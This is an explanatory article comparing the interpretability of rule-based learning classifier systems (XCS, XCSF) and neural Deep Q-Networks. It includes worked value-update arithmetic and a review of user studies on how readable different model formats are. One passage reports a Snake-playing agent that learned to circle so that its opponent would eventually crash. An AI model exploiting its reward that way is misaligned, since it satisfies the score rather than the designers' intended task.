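# Interpretability of rule-based and neural value and policy representations in adaptive learning systems

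## How do rule-based and neural learners estimate payoffs and choose actions?

An adaptive learning system is a program that chooses actions, receives a numerical reward for them, and revises its expectations accordingly. A typical example is a traffic-light controller that measures the traffic on each approach, picks a signal plan, records how long the cars then wait, and corrects its estimate of how well that plan suits that kind of traffic. Some systems store what they learn as if-then rules, each of which a person can read on its own. Others store it in the weights of a neural network, which are thousands or millions of numbers, almost none of which means anything by itself.

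Interpretability is the degree to which a person can tell, from what a system has stored, what it will do and why. Rules have a reputation for being interpretable and neural networks for performing well, and much research tries to combine these strengths. Judging that research requires knowing what each kind of learner computes. Both estimate the same quantity and choose actions by comparing their estimates, so they are more alike than the contrast between readable rules and opaque weights suggests.

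### The learning problem

Reinforcement learning is learning by trial and error from rewards. Its standard model is the Markov decision process, which Bishop and Gallagher (2020) write as $(S, A, T, R, \gamma)$ in *Optimality-based Analysis of XCSF Compaction in Discrete Reinforcement Learning*. $S$ is the set of states, or situations the learner can be in, and $A$ is the set of actions. The transition function $T$ gives the probability of each next state, $R$ gives the reward, and $\gamma$ is a discount factor between 0 and 1. The learner doesn't know $T$ or $R$ and can only act and observe the next reward and state.

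The test environment is a frozen lake, represented as an eight-by-eight grid in which some cells are holes. The agent can move left, down, right or up, and its state is its pair of coordinates. Reaching the goal earns a reward of 1, every other move earns 0, and falling into a hole ends the episode. In one variant the ice is slippery, and with probability 0.1 the agent slides at a right angle to the direction it chose.

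Almost every move on this lake gives no reward, so the immediate reward is a poor guide and the learner must estimate what each move leads to. It discounts later rewards, multiplying them by $\gamma$ for each step of delay, so short routes to the goal have higher values than long ones. With Bishop and Gallagher's $\gamma$ of 0.95 and no slipping, the move into the goal has a value of 1, the move before it 0.95, and the first of ten moves on a shortest path $0.95^9$, or about 0.63. A lower $\gamma$ reduces distant rewards more. Drugowitsch and Barry (2005), in *XCS with Eligibility Traces*, used 0.71 in a world where the goal is seven steps from the start, so the first correct step has a value of only about 0.13.

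The payoff of taking action $a$ in state $s$ is the expected total discounted reward from taking $a$ and acting as well as possible afterwards. The value function, or Q-function, assigns a payoff to every state-action pair, and $Q^*$ denotes the correct one. A policy maps states to actions. Given $Q^*$, the best policy is to take the action with the highest value in each state, which is called the greedy policy. Value-based learners, including both kinds discussed here, store payoff estimates instead of a separate policy and derive each action from them when it is needed. An explanation of why such a system acted as it did therefore has to begin by comparing its estimated payoffs.

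Q-learning, which Christopher Watkins introduced in 1989, builds up the estimates from experience. After taking action $a$ in state $s$, receiving reward $r$ and arriving in state $s'$, the learner makes the correction

$$Q(s,a) \leftarrow Q(s,a) + \beta\left(r + \gamma \max_{a'} Q(s',a') - Q(s,a)\right).$$

The target, $r + \gamma \max_{a'} Q(s',a')$, is the reward just received plus the discounted value of the best next action. The learning rate $\beta$ sets how far the old estimate moves towards it. Suppose the agent on the lake is two moves from the goal, with an estimate of 0 for its current move and 1 for the next. With $\gamma = 0.95$, the target is $0 + 0.95 \times 1 = 0.95$, and a learning rate of 0.1 raises the estimate from 0 to 0.095. Repeated visits bring the estimate closer to 0.95, and the estimates for earlier moves then rise in turn, one step further back from the goal at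 a time.

An agent that always took the action it currently rates highest might never find a better one, so learners of this kind take some actions at random. The simplest version of Q-learning stores its estimates in a table, which needs at most 64 × 4 = 256 entries for the frozen lake. A table is not feasible for a controller that reads a dozen continuous sensors, so the learner needs a more compact function, such as a population of rules or a neural network.

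### One cycle of XCS

A learning classifier system keeps a population of if-then rules, called "classifiers", scores them by experience and breeds new ones with an evolutionary algorithm. Bull (2014), in *A Brief History of Learning Classifier Systems*, traces John Holland's idea from the first working system, which Holland built with Judith Reitman in 1978, to XCS, which Stewart Wilson published in 1995 and which has become the most studied system of the family. In the architecture Holland settled on in 1980, a rule's fitness, which determines its chances of reproducing, depended on the reward it had received. A rule with a high average reward could do well even if its reward varied widely from one situation to the next. In XCS, Wilson made fitness depend only on how accurately the rule predicts its payoff.

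Because of that change, a rule that correctly predicts a payoff of zero can be as fit as one that correctly predicts a large payoff, so XCS retains knowledge about bad actions as well as good ones. According to *Pittsburgh Learning Classifier Systems for Explainable Reinforcement Learning* (2023), XCS ideally learns about every state-action pair. Together, its rules approximate the whole value function.

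Each rule has a condition, an action, a payoff prediction $p$, an estimate $\varepsilon$ of that prediction's error, and a fitness $F$. The prediction $p$ is the payoff expected from taking the action when the input matches the condition. The rule also stores values such as its update count and its numerosity, the number of identical copies it represents. For binary inputs, the condition is a string of 0, 1 and the wildcard #, so 1#1 matches both 101 and 111. For continuous inputs, the condition is usually one interval per input, which defines a box in the input space.

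Butz and Wilson (2002), in *An algorithmic description of XCS*, set the procedure out in pseudo-code, and Christensen and Tomforde (2022), in *Reinforcement learning as a basis for cross domain fusion of heterogeneous data*, illustrate one pass through it with numbers. Their input is a list of readings that begins with 0.13 and ends with 0.85. The system first compares it with the condition of every rule in the population. One rule for action A-05 requires the first reading to lie between 0.75 and 0.85, so it drops out. A rule for A-03 drops out because its last interval runs only from 0.77 to 0.79. Five rules remain, and they form the match set:

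| Action | Predicted payoff | Error | Fitness |
|---|---|---|---|
| A-12 | 43 | 0.05 | 0.98 |
| A-12 | 23 | 0.66 | 0.51 |
| A-19 | 49 | 0.01 | 0.99 |
| A-19 | 46 | 0.02 | 0.96 |
| A-28 | 9 | 0.47 | 0.42 |

(As printed, the A-19 rule that predicts 46 has a last interval from 0.90 to 0.96, which would exclude the reading of 0.85. This looks like a slip in the figure, whose arithmetic treats the rule as matching.)

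Several rules can bear on the same action and disagree, as the two for A-12 do here. XCS settles the matter with an average in which fitter rules count for more. For each action in the match set $[M]$ it computes

$$PA(a) = \frac{\sum_{j \in [M],\, a_j = a} p_j F_j}{\sum_{j \in [M],\, a_j = a} F_j},$$

and the list of results is the prediction array. For A-12 this gives (43 × 0.98 + 23 × 0.51) / (0.98 + 0.51) = 36.15. A plain average would have given 33, but the rule that predicts 43 has the better record and pulls the estimate up. For A-19 the result is (49 × 0.99 + 46 × 0.96) / (0.99 + 0.96) = 47.52. A-28 has a single rule and keeps its 9.

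A greedy system would choose A-19, but whether the system chooses greedily depends on its exploration scheme. Christensen and Tomforde describe a roulette wheel that selects each action with probability proportional to its estimate, so A-19 would come up about 51% of the time, A-12 39% and A-28 10%. In *XCS Classifier System with Experience Replay*, Stein, Maier and colleagues (2020) use a system that takes a random action with a fixed probability and otherwise takes the one with the highest estimate. Drugowitsch and Barry alternate entirely random episodes with entirely greedy ones. To explain a single action during learning, an observer has to know which scheme was running, because the rules explain the estimates but not a random draw.

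Say the system picks A-19. The two A-19 rules now form the action set, the system carries out the action, and a payoff $P$ comes back. In a task where every decision stands alone, $P$ is simply the reward. Where decisions come in sequence, the system waits one step, computes the prediction array for the next state, and uses

$$P = r + \gamma \max_{a} PA(a)$$

to update the action set of the step before. This is the Q-learning target with a rule population in place of the table. The match is not exact: Drugowitsch and Barry point out that XCS computes the next prediction array before it has applied the latest correction, so its updates lag one step behind those of Q-learning proper.

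Each rule $j$ in the action set then goes through five calculations, with the same learning rate $\beta$ throughout:

$$\varepsilon_j \leftarrow \varepsilon_j + \beta\left(|P - p_j| - \varepsilon_j\right)$$

$$p_j \leftarrow p_j + \beta\left(P - p_j\right)$$

$$\kappa_j = \begin{cases} 1 & \text{if } \varepsilon_j < \varepsilon_0 \\ \alpha\left(\varepsilon_j / \varepsilon_0\right)^{-\nu} & \text{otherwise} \end{cases}$$

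$$\kappa'_j = \frac{\kappa_j}{\sum_{i \in [A]} \kappa_i}$$

$$F_j \leftarrow F_j + \beta\left(\kappa'_j - F_j\right)$$

The first two lines move the error and the prediction towards their latest observed values. The accuracy $\kappa$ is 1 for any error below the tolerance $\varepsilon_0$ and falls steeply above it. With $\alpha = 0.1$ and $\nu = 5$, the values used by Drugowitsch and Barry and also by Bishop and Gallagher, a rule whose error is twice the tolerance has an accuracy of 0.003. The last two lines divide each rule's accuracy by the total for the action set $[A]$ and move the rule's fitness towards that share.

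With an invented payoff of 60 and a learning rate of 0.2, the prediction of 49 rises by a fifth of the gap, to 51.2, and the prediction of 46 rises to 48.8. If the printed errors are in the same units as the payoffs, they rise from 0.01 to about 2.2 and from 0.02 to about 2.8. With a tolerance of 1, also invented, both rules now count as inaccurate, but the rule with the closer prediction has 77% of the total accuracy in the set. Its fitness falls from 0.99 to 0.95, while the other rule's falls from 0.96 to 0.81. The system's estimate for A-19 in this situation rises from 47.52 to 50.1, and the rest of the population stays the same.

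Fitness is competitive because the shares within an action set add up to 1. The two rules in the figure both have a fitness near 1, which they could not keep for long if they always appeared together. A high fitness therefore means that a rule is accurate compared with the rules it appears alongside, not necessarily that it is accurate in absolute terms. For roughly the first $1/\beta$ updates of a new rule, XCS uses a plain average of the values seen so far, so that arbitrary starting values quickly lose their influence.

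### Where the rules come from

When no rule matches the current input, as happens when the system starts with an empty population, XCS creates a matching rule in a step called covering. The new rule's condition also matches some other inputs, because it has wildcards at random positions or an interval around each reading. In the basic version, the rule's action is random. Covering guarantees that the system can respond to a situation it has never met, but the response is a guess, and the rule's payoff prediction is a placeholder until experience improves it.

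The genetic algorithm refines the rules. When the average time since XCS last bred from the rules in the action set exceeds a threshold (25 steps for Drugowitsch and Barry, 50 for Bishop and Gallagher), it picks two parents from that set by fitness, recombines and mutates copies of them, and adds the offspring to the population. Wilson originally drew parents from the match set but restricted them to the action set in 1998, because a generalisation that suits one action may make no sense for another. When the population exceeds its size limit, XCS deletes rules from anywhere in it, preferably those in crowded action sets.

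Breeding locally and deleting globally has a useful side effect, which Wilson called the generalization hypothesis. Imagine two equally accurate rules for the same action, one of which covers everything the other covers and more. The wider rule appears in more action sets, so it gets more chances to reproduce, while both face the same risk of deletion. Over time the wider rule displaces the narrower one. Martin Butz and colleagues later put a formula to this pressure. If $s([P])$ is the average specificity of the population, the fraction of each condition that is not a wildcard, then in a random population the average specificity of an action set is

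$$s([A]) = \frac{s([P])}{2 - s([P])}.$$

A population with half its positions specified therefore breeds from action sets with only a third specified. Conditions stop widening when further generality would make predictions inaccurate. A rule for "move right" that covers both open ice and a cell beside a hole combines different payoffs, so its prediction falls between them and its error rises. Such a rule is overgeneral, and the steep accuracy function is meant to keep it from reproducing. If all goes well, the population ends up with the widest conditions that still permit accurate predictions, which is also what a human reader would want. Bull says XCS has the potential to reach this outcome, but existing proofs cover only restricted classes of problem.

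### Rules that compute their payoff

A standard XCS rule predicts one number for its entire box. On the frozen lake that is wasteful, since payoffs fall off smoothly with distance from the goal and a constant is right only over a small patch. In 2002 Wilson proposed XCSF, in which each rule computes its prediction from the input. In the basic version the computation is linear:

$$p_j(x) = w_0 + w_1 x_1 + \dots + w_d x_d.$$

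Everything else in the cycle stays as it was, except that the rule now adjusts its weights $w$ where it used to adjust its single prediction:

$$\Delta w_i = \frac{\eta}{\lVert x' \rVert^2}\,\left(P - p_j(x)\right) x'_i,$$

where $x'$ is the input with a constant 1 placed in front and $\eta$ is a learning rate. Take a rule with one input and weights $w_0 = 10$ and $w_1 = 20$. At $x_1 = 0.5$ it predicts 20. If the payoff is 25 and $\eta$ is 0.2, the weights become 10.8 and 20.4 and the prediction at the same input becomes 21, a fifth of the way to the payoff. The correction also tilts the line a little, so the prediction changes by a different amount elsewhere in the box.

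In Bishop and Gallagher's lake, a few such rules can cover the rows without holes, but the area around a hole needs many small ones. The weights are still readable, at least when there are few inputs, though they are more to take in than a single number. A coefficient of 20 on a reading means that, within the box and for that action, the expected payoff rises by 20 for each unit of the reading. The weights are learned by gradient descent, the family of methods that also trains neural networks. *Kolmogorov-Arnold Classifier Systems as Universal Approximators* (2026) trains its XCSF rules with Adam, a standard optimiser from deep learning. The local model does not have to be linear, and some researchers have put small networks inside the rules.

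### One network for all states

The Deep Q-Network, or DQN, which Volodymyr Mnih and colleagues at DeepMind presented in 2013, uses a single neural network as its value function. The network takes the state as input and outputs one payoff estimate per action. Each layer computes weighted sums of its inputs and applies a simple nonlinear function. As in XCS, the learner chooses the action with the highest estimate except when it explores. DQN has no match set because it has no rules to match, and it uses the same weights $\theta$ for every state.

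Training compares the network's estimate with the Q-learning target and penalises the squared difference,

$$\left(r + \gamma \max_{a'} Q(s',a';\bar\theta) - Q(s,a;\theta)\right)^2.$$

Gradient descent then shifts each weight slightly in the direction that reduces the penalty. Because the target depends on the network's estimates, it would move with every correction. DQN therefore commonly keeps a second copy of the network, with weights $\bar\theta$ fixed for a number of steps, and computes the targets from that copy. *Adaptive hybrid coupling with operator inference, the overlapping Schwarz alternating method* (2026), which uses DQN to make choices during a numerical simulation, adds two refinements that are now common. It separates the choice of the best next action from the estimate of that action's value, because the maximum of noisy estimates tends to be too high. It also replaces the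 squared penalty with one that is less sensitive to occasional large errors.

The same paper explains why it uses a network instead of a table. Because all states share the weights, the learned function varies smoothly, and the network can give sensible estimates for states that never occurred in training. XCS also generalises, but only within the boxes defined by its rules. If an input falls outside every box, the match set is empty and covering must create a new rule, so the gap is visible in the population. A network returns a number for any input, including inputs unlike any in its training data.

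Sharing weights across states also causes problems during training. An experience changes only the rules in one action set in XCS, but in a DQN it can change every weight and so alter the estimates for unrelated states. Successive experiences also resemble one another, since an agent in one corner of the lake will still be near it a moment later. Stein and colleagues explain that a network trained on such a stream can oscillate or diverge, and can lose what it learned about rare but important transitions.

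DQN addresses this problem with experience replay. The learner stores each experience as a quadruple $(s, a, r, s')$ in a fixed-size memory, where new entries replace the oldest once the memory is full. At every step it trains on a small batch drawn at random from the memory. The batch mixes experiences from different times and places, which breaks up the correlation, and the learner can reuse each experience many times. Stein and colleagues also added a replay memory to the rule-based XCS, so that each remembered experience goes through matching and updating again and can trigger another run of the genetic algorithm. XCS then needed fewer experiences to learn single-decision tasks, but in tasks with long chains of actions, replay risked worsening difficulties that XCS already had.

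### XCS as a value function

Rule-based and neural learners have much the same outer loop, but accounts of XCS tend to obscure this by describing the whole loop as peculiar to classifier systems. Lanzi and Loiacono (2025), in *A Proposal for a Leaner Narrative of Learning Classifier Systems*, criticise this habit, which they trace to how researchers presented the first systems almost fifty years ago. They propose describing XCS simply as an approximator of state-action values. Schönberner, Shiraishi and colleagues (2026), in *Recent advances in evolutionary rule-based machine learning (2024 to 2026)*, summarise the proposal as three functions. The first creates an XCS instance from its parameters, ActionValues(*s*) returns the prediction array for state *s*, and Update(*s*, *a*, *P*) corrects the matching rules for action *a* using the payoff *P*.

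A DQN offers the same operations. Discounting, exploration and the construction of the target all lie outside them, so an engineer could in principle swap one approximator for the other without changing the surrounding program. Techniques can also move between the two. The survey reports that Schönberner and Tomforde applied DQN's fixed target to XCSF and saw slight to moderate gains in most of the environments where they expected it to help. For interpretability, this restatement narrows the difference to what happens inside the two functions. In XCS, ActionValues takes a weighted average over a handful of rules, each with a stated region and a track record, while in a DQN it is a pass through all the weights.

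Engineers of self-adapting technical systems, which must adjust to changing circumstances without a human operator, adopted XCS early. Schönberner and colleagues call it a go-to method for such systems, but add that researchers have rarely benchmarked it against other reinforcement learning methods. How XCS works may partly explain its appeal. It learns from each experience while the system is running, and covering supplies a response when circumstances change. A traffic controller can update its rules for the morning rush without changing those for the night, as long as the rules' conditions are narrow enough. Engineers can also inspect the rules directly. A recent example is TinyXCS, a controller for small networked devices, which uses the current workload, network congestion and battery level to select how much of the work the device should process itself.

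Christensen and Tomforde use urban traffic as their scenario. Each intersection controller would combine data from its own induction loops and cameras with data from neighbouring controllers, and city-level information would add expected traffic patterns and reports of unusual events. They want the performance of deep learning, but they also require that people can interpret the system's current knowledge at all times. They propose keeping the XCS cycle and augmenting or replacing parts of it with deep networks. Covering is one of the steps that would use what a network has learned. The paper is a research agenda without experiments, and it leaves open how readable the rules would remain after these changes.

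## Why are rules easier to inspect than a neural network, and do people find them so?

Researchers can mean different things when they call a model interpretable. In *The Mythos of Model Interpretability*, Lipton (2016) complained that papers claim the property without defining it. He distinguished post-hoc explanation, in which a separate method accounts for a decision after training, from three kinds of transparency, which concern how the model itself works. A model is simulatable if a person can take the input and the parameters and work through every calculation that leads to the output in a reasonable time. It is decomposable if each input, parameter and calculation has its own intuitive explanation. It is algorithmically transparent if people understand the training procedure, for instance well enough to prove that it will converge.

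Lipton wrote about supervised learning, where a model learns from labelled examples, but the definitions also apply fairly easily to XCS and DQN. The clearest advantage of rules is decomposability. Whether a person can simulate them depends on how many there are, and their training is not much easier to understand than a network's.

### Following the whole computation

In the worked example above, five XCS rules matched the input, and anyone with a pocket calculator can check the averages that decided between the actions. A small DQN with four inputs, two hidden layers of 64 units and two possible actions has 4,610 weights and biases, and each decision takes 4,480 multiplications. Each multiplication is easy, but doing them all by hand would be impractical, and a person who did so would still not know why the answer was right.

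Lipton points out that a large model may need little work to make a single decision. A balanced decision tree with 1,024 leaves is far too big to take in, but each input passes through only ten tests. In XCS, any rule in the population might match, so every rule has to be checked. Büttner and von Mammen, in *Training a Reinforcement Learning Agent based on XCS in a Competitive Snake Environment*, allowed their system up to 2,000 rules, so someone working by hand would have to check as many as 2,000 conditions before doing any averaging. In practice, a program prints the matching rules and a person checks what follows from them.

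That is enough to explain one decision, but predicting what the system will do in general requires understanding the whole population. Lipton argues that "neither linear models, rule-based systems, nor decision trees are intrinsically interpretable". An unwieldy rule list can be less transparent than a compact neural network. *Principles and Practice of Explainable Machine Learning* (2020) makes the same point about very large numbers of simple rules, which nobody can work through in their head.

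### Parts that mean something

Büttner and von Mammen's system plays Snake, a video game in which a growing snake hunts for apples. Its input is 14 yes-or-no facts, such as whether the way forward is free, whether an apple is directly ahead, and whether the opponent's head is somewhere to the left. A rule over these inputs is close to an English sentence, such as "if an apple is directly ahead and the way is free, moving forward has a certain expected payoff." The payoff prediction and error estimate are both in units of reward, but fitness is harder to interpret on its own because it is relative.

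A DQN could take the same 14 facts as input and would also output one payoff estimate per action, so its inputs and outputs are as meaningful as those of XCS. Its individual weights are harder to interpret. A weight in the first layer determines how strongly "apple directly ahead" affects one hidden unit, but nobody assigned that unit a meaning, and its effect on the payoff estimate depends on all the later weights and on what the other units are doing. An engineer therefore learns almost nothing from knowing that a weight is 0.37, but can check a rule's payoff prediction of 43 against the log.

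Rules lose this advantage when their inputs mean nothing to the reader. Lipton notes that decomposability excludes models with heavily engineered or anonymous features. Putting a condition on the brightness of pixel 4,711 into a rule does not make it more informative. Heider, Stegherr and colleagues (2022) write in *Investigating the Impact of Independent Rule Fitnesses in a Learning Classifier System* that a learning classifier system can become less transparent because of how its inputs are encoded, how many rules it has, and whether it uses complicated conditions or local models.

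Even a simple linear model can mislead. In Lipton's example, the association between vaccination and flu risk may be positive or negative depending on whether the model also includes old age, infancy or a weak immune system. The linear rules of XCSF can be misread in the same way. A positive coefficient on one traffic sensor doesn't show that more traffic there causes a higher payoff, and the sign might flip if the engineer added another sensor.

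### Understanding the training

Each XCS update is a few lines of arithmetic, but a population results from thousands of updates, random mutations and deletions, so the quality of the rules an engineer reads depends partly on chance. Heider and colleagues ran XCSF and their own rule learner, SupRB, 64 times on each of four regression datasets, varying the random seed and the split of the data. On three of the four, a few XCSF runs were far worse than the rest. On a dataset about cooling buildings, XCSF had a lower median error than SupRB (0.014 against 0.026) but a higher mean error because of those bad runs. These were supervised tasks, without long chains of actions.

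A model can be easy to read and still train unpredictably. In *Optimization Methods for Interpretable Differentiable Decision Trees in Reinforcement Learning*, Silva, Killian and colleagues (2019) trained decision trees by gradient descent, after replacing each yes-or-no test with a smooth function that gradient descent can adjust. They analysed the smallest case, a tree with one test and two leaves, in a world of four positions in a row. The best threshold for the test is 2.5, halfway between the second and third positions. Under Q-learning, the update vanished at five thresholds, including the best one, so training could stall at any of the other four. Under a policy gradient, which adjusts the probabilities of actions directly, the update vanished at only one threshold, about 2.465.

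*Principles and Practice of Explainable Machine Learning* and *Interpretable ML Under the Microscope* (2026) use the term "algorithmic transparency" differently, applying it to the procedure that leads from input to output. XCS does well by this definition because its matching and averaging can be inspected, but the definition doesn't cover training.

### What one update changes

Updating a rule changes only the estimates for inputs that the rule matches, whereas updating a shared weight in a neural network also changes estimates for other inputs. This property of rules isn't on Lipton's list, and it matters most for a system that keeps learning while in use.

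Two states and two weights are enough to see the difference. Suppose a learner estimates the payoff of some action as $Q = w_1x_1 + w_2x_2$, with weights $w = (2, 3)$. State A has the features (1, 1), so its estimate is 5. State B has the features (0, 1), so its estimate is 3. The agent visits A, and the Q-learning target turns out to be 10. Gradient descent with a learning rate $\alpha$ of 0.1 makes the correction

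$$w \leftarrow w + \alpha\,(10 - 5)\,x_A = (2, 3) + 0.5 \times (1, 1) = (2.5,\ 3.5).$$

The estimate for A rises from 5 to 6, as intended. The estimate for B also rises, from 3 to 3.5, although the agent has not visited B. If the agent kept returning to A until A's estimate reached 10, the weights would be (4.5, 5.5) and B's estimate would be 5.5.

Suppose a second action is available in B, with a payoff of 4. At the start the agent would choose that action, since 4 is more than 3, but by the end it would choose the first one, since 5.5 is more than 4. An engineer who searches the log for an experience in B that caused this change won't find one.

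The size of the side effect follows from the same arithmetic:

$$\Delta Q(B) = \alpha\,\bigl(\text{target} - Q(A)\bigr)\,(x_A \cdot x_B).$$

The last factor is the inner product of the two feature vectors, which is 1 here. If the states shared no active features, it would be 0 and B's estimate would not change. In a DQN, the gradients of the two estimates with respect to the weights replace the feature vectors, and the formula holds approximately for small steps. Two states that look unrelated to a person can have overlapping gradients, and the stored weights contain no list of such states.

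An engineer can see from the rules in advance which inputs an update might affect. Written as binary strings, A is 11 and B is 01. The table compares three ways of storing the estimates, using the same visit to A, target and learning rate for each.

| Storage | Estimate for A | Estimate for B |
|---|---|---|
| Two shared weights | 5 → 6 | 3 → 3.5 |
| Two rules, 11 and 01 | 5 → 5.5 | 3 → 3 |
| One rule, #1 | 4 → 4.6 | 4 → 4.6 |

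The single rule #1 matches both states, so learning in A changes B's estimate here too. Updates stay local only when conditions are narrow, and each wildcard makes them less local. But the condition shows exactly which states an update can affect, so a reader of #1 can see that what the system learns in A will also apply in B.

Spillover is how a learner generalises, so it isn't a defect in itself. If B resembles A, the rise to 3.5 is a correct guess that saves a visit. But spillover also means that a change in behaviour no longer has an obvious local cause.

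Updates in XCS are also less local than the two-rule case suggests. Every rule in the action set learns from the payoff, so an update affects every input that any of those rules matches. Because fitness is a share, one rule's gain reduces its neighbours' influence, even on inputs the first rule doesn't match. Deletion can remove a rule from anywhere in the population. In tasks with sequences of actions, a changed estimate for A also changes the targets of the states that lead to A, as in any form of Q-learning, but only when the agent revisits those states.

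Heider and colleagues use "locality" in a stricter sense, to mean that a rule's fitness changes only when that rule changes. XCS lacks this property, but SupRB has it. SupRB first searches for good rules one at a time and then selects a small subset of them to make predictions, so an engineer can judge a rule's fitness without looking at competing rules.

### Working on one rule at a time

Because rules are local, changing one immediately affects only the states that match its condition, and an engineer can work out the consequences beforehand. In the worked example, action A-12 had an estimate of 36.15 and A-19 had 47.52. One of the two A-12 rules predicted 23 and had a poor record. Deleting it would raise the estimate for A-12 to 43, which is still below A-19's. Lowering the prediction of the better A-19 rule from 49 to 20 would reduce the estimate for A-19 to 32.8, and a greedy system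 would then switch to A-12. By contrast, changing one weight in a DQN can shift the estimates for every state, and finding out which actions change means running the network on all the states that matter.

An XCS rule predicts an action's payoff but doesn't decide whether to take the action, so reading a single rule never shows what the system will do. The A-12 rule predicts 43, for example, but A-19 is worth almost 48. Learning can also undo edits. With a learning rate of 0.2, a prediction that someone has lowered from 49 to 20 rises to 39.5 after five more payoffs of 49, and the genetic algorithm or covering can recreate a deleted rule. To make a change last, the engineer has to switch off learning for that rule or forbid the action by some other means.

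Büttner and von Mammen praise rules because people can write them as well as read them, which would let an expert supply a beginner's knowledge of the game before training starts, but they left this for future work. When one of their agents started going in circles, which won most games because the opponent eventually crashed, they cut the penalty for losing from 100 to 10 so that the agent would explore more freely, and continued from there without repairing its rules. They would have done the same with a neural network. This is only one project, but it suggests that people who can edit an agent's rules won't always find that the easiest way to fix it.

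### What happened when people tried

The case for rules so far rests on their structure. Whether people understand them better is an empirical question, and papers answer it more confidently than the evidence supports. Ringer and Tokic (2026), in *Interpretable reinforcement learning with decision-tree pruning*, write that human-subject studies have consistently found decision trees more interpretable than neural policies. They cite Alex Freitas and Lipton, but neither work is a human-subject study of neural policies. Freitas's 2014 article is a position paper on classification models. Lipton, in a conceptual essay with no experiments, disputes the idea that trees are inherently interpretable.

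Silva and colleagues gave 15 people three controllers for balancing a pole on a moving cart: a decision tree, a decision list (a chain of if-then rules tried in order) and a neural network. The participants traced five example states through each controller and predicted the action. They rated the tree and the list significantly higher than the network for usability and interpretability, and finished significantly faster with them.

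To spare the participants frustration, Silva and colleagues used an unrealistically simple network, with its activation functions removed and its weights reduced to binary values. This made the network easier to follow, so the direction of the result is probably right, and when the participants saw the full version afterwards, they consistently said they would have given up on it. But the conclusions rest on ratings and times, not on how many predictions were correct. The task also tested whether people could trace a diagram for a given input, which requires much less than knowing how the controller behaves in general.

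Two members of the same team also co-wrote a paper on a larger experiment that did measure accuracy. In *Specifying and Interpreting Reinforcement Learning Policies through Simulatable Machine Learning*, Tambwekar, Silva and colleagues (2021) recruited 231 people online and showed them a simulated car on a three-lane highway. Each participant watched short clips and made four predictions about the car's next actions, then made four more with the help of an explanation. The explanation was a decision tree, a prose description, a simplified and indented version of that prose, or a program of if-else statements.

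Participants made the most accurate predictions with the tree. In the regression, it was associated with about 1.3 more correct answers out of four than the simplified text and 1.1 more than the ordinary prose. But participants rated the simplified text as more useful than the tree or the program. Those with little background in computer science also scored better with the simplified text than with the tree or the program, and some found the program discouraging. One called it "functionally useless", and another began to doubt answers they had been sure of.

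This is awkward for rule-based learning, because if-else statements are the format closest to what XCS stores. All the explanations described decision-tree policies, so readability here depended on the presentation and the reader as well as the model. Tambwekar and colleagues' results show that people's preferences among explanations are a poor guide to which one they understand, but they can't show that rules are easier to interpret than neural networks, because the study didn't include a network.

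An older experiment on classification also found a disadvantage for rules. *An empirical evaluation of the comprehensibility of decision table, tree and rule* (2011) compared decision tables, binary trees, ordinary if-then rules, and oblique rules, whose conditions test a weighted sum of several inputs instead of one input at a time. Participants solved problems significantly more accurately, quickly and confidently with decision tables, which lay out combinations of conditions in a grid, than with the other formats. They also voted the tables the easiest to use. An engineer with a small population of rules might therefore find it easier to use when printed as a table.

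All of these formats are probably easier to read than an XCS population. A tree sends each input to exactly one leaf, and a decision list stops at the first rule that fits, so the reader can see the action directly. A reader of an XCS population first has to average the matching rules for each action. None of these experiments asked people to do that, so their results are best taken as an upper limit on how well XCS would fare.

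### Short rules and convincing rules

XCS favours general rules, which test few inputs. This seems right for ease of reading, because people find a model with a few long rules harder to understand than one with more, shorter rules, even when the total length is the same.

However, a rule that is easy to read isn't necessarily believable. Kliegr (2017) collected nearly 3,000 human judgments in experiments that included asking people which of two learned rules was more plausible. People showed no strong preference for the shorter rule, and in some domains they slightly preferred the longer one. One possible explanation is the conjunction fallacy, the tendency to judge a detailed description more probable than a more general one that includes it. Adding "and the road is wet" to a rule's condition can't make it cover more cases, but it can make the rule sound more like an explanation.

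This matters wherever a person approves rules before a system uses them. If the operators of a traffic controller judge rules by how plausible they sound, they may reject a short rule with an excellent record and accept a longer one whose extra conditions don't improve it. Showing the error estimate and the number of updates next to each rule would give them a better basis for judging. Shortening rules is worthwhile for other reasons, and often sacrifices little accuracy. Kliegr's method for trimming the rules produced by an established rule learner removed 53% of the conditions on average over 22 datasets, with no loss of accuracy.

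### Measuring interpretability without people

Most researchers skip user studies because they are slow and expensive. The simplest substitute is to infer interpretability from the model's form. *A Survey of Explainable Reinforcement Learning* (Saulières, 2026) lists 54 works whose policies count as understandable because of their form, including 12 that use rules and 10 that use decision trees. *SPOT* (Xiong, Chumpitaz-Flores and colleagues, 2025) applies Lipton's terms to make this inference. It calls a decision tree of limited size simulatable, because a person can follow the path by hand, and decomposable, because each test is an understandable rule. Its example is a tree of depth two for a four-by-four frozen lake. Such a tree has at most three tests and four leaves, so no experiment is needed to show that people can follow it. Larger trees have the same form, but it becomes doubtful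 that people can follow them.

Counting parts at least distinguishes large models from small ones. Ringer and Tokic measure interpretability by the number of leaves in a decision tree. They train trees of up to 1,024 leaves to imitate neural networks, then prune them step by step while checking the reward. On the pole-balancing task, they pruned a tree from eight leaves to six with no loss of performance. They report that pruning consistently improves interpretability, but this is true by definition when leaf count is the measure. They acknowledge that a larger tree with clear attributes could be easier to read than a smaller one, and that controlled user studies are still necessary. *What makes classification trees comprehensible* (2016) similarly objects that equating comprehensibility with low complexity can produce models that are too simple to be accurate and are not comprehensible either.

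Ringer and Tokic's approach builds on work by Hector Kohler and colleagues, who proposed in 2025 to evaluate interpretability by distilling policies into programs. A simpler model learns to imitate a trained network from examples of states and the actions the network takes in them. The researchers then compare the resulting programs by measures such as size. Kohler's framework allows small neural networks as well as trees, so it doesn't assume that one kind of model is more interpretable, which is an improvement on judging models by their form. However, the measurements are taken on the imitation, so they apply to the original network only as far as the two behave alike.

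A more promising approach is to base an automatic score on tests of human understanding. *Learning a Formula of Interpretability to Learn Interpretable Formulas* (2020) describes a survey that turned two of Lipton's ideas into test questions. For simulatability, respondents picked the output of a mathematical formula from several options. For decomposability, they judged how the formula would behave as one variable moved through an interval. The share of correct answers was used to develop a score that a computer can calculate for new formulas. This score is still a proxy, but unlike a leaf count, which reflects an intuition about size, it approximates people's success at a task.

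Rule populations would need a separate survey, because counting rules is not the same as counting leaves. Each leaf of a tree covers one region and gives one answer, whereas XCS rules overlap, and each combination of matching rules can give a different average. With a single input, ten overlapping intervals for the same action can divide their combined range into as many as 19 segments, each with its own estimate. With more inputs, the number of regions can grow much faster.

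## How many rules can a person still read?

Even clear rules become unreadable when there are too many of them, but research on XCS and related systems hasn't established how many is too many. A rule population should at least be shorter than the lookup table it replaces. This rough test requires no human subjects, and XCS can fail it.

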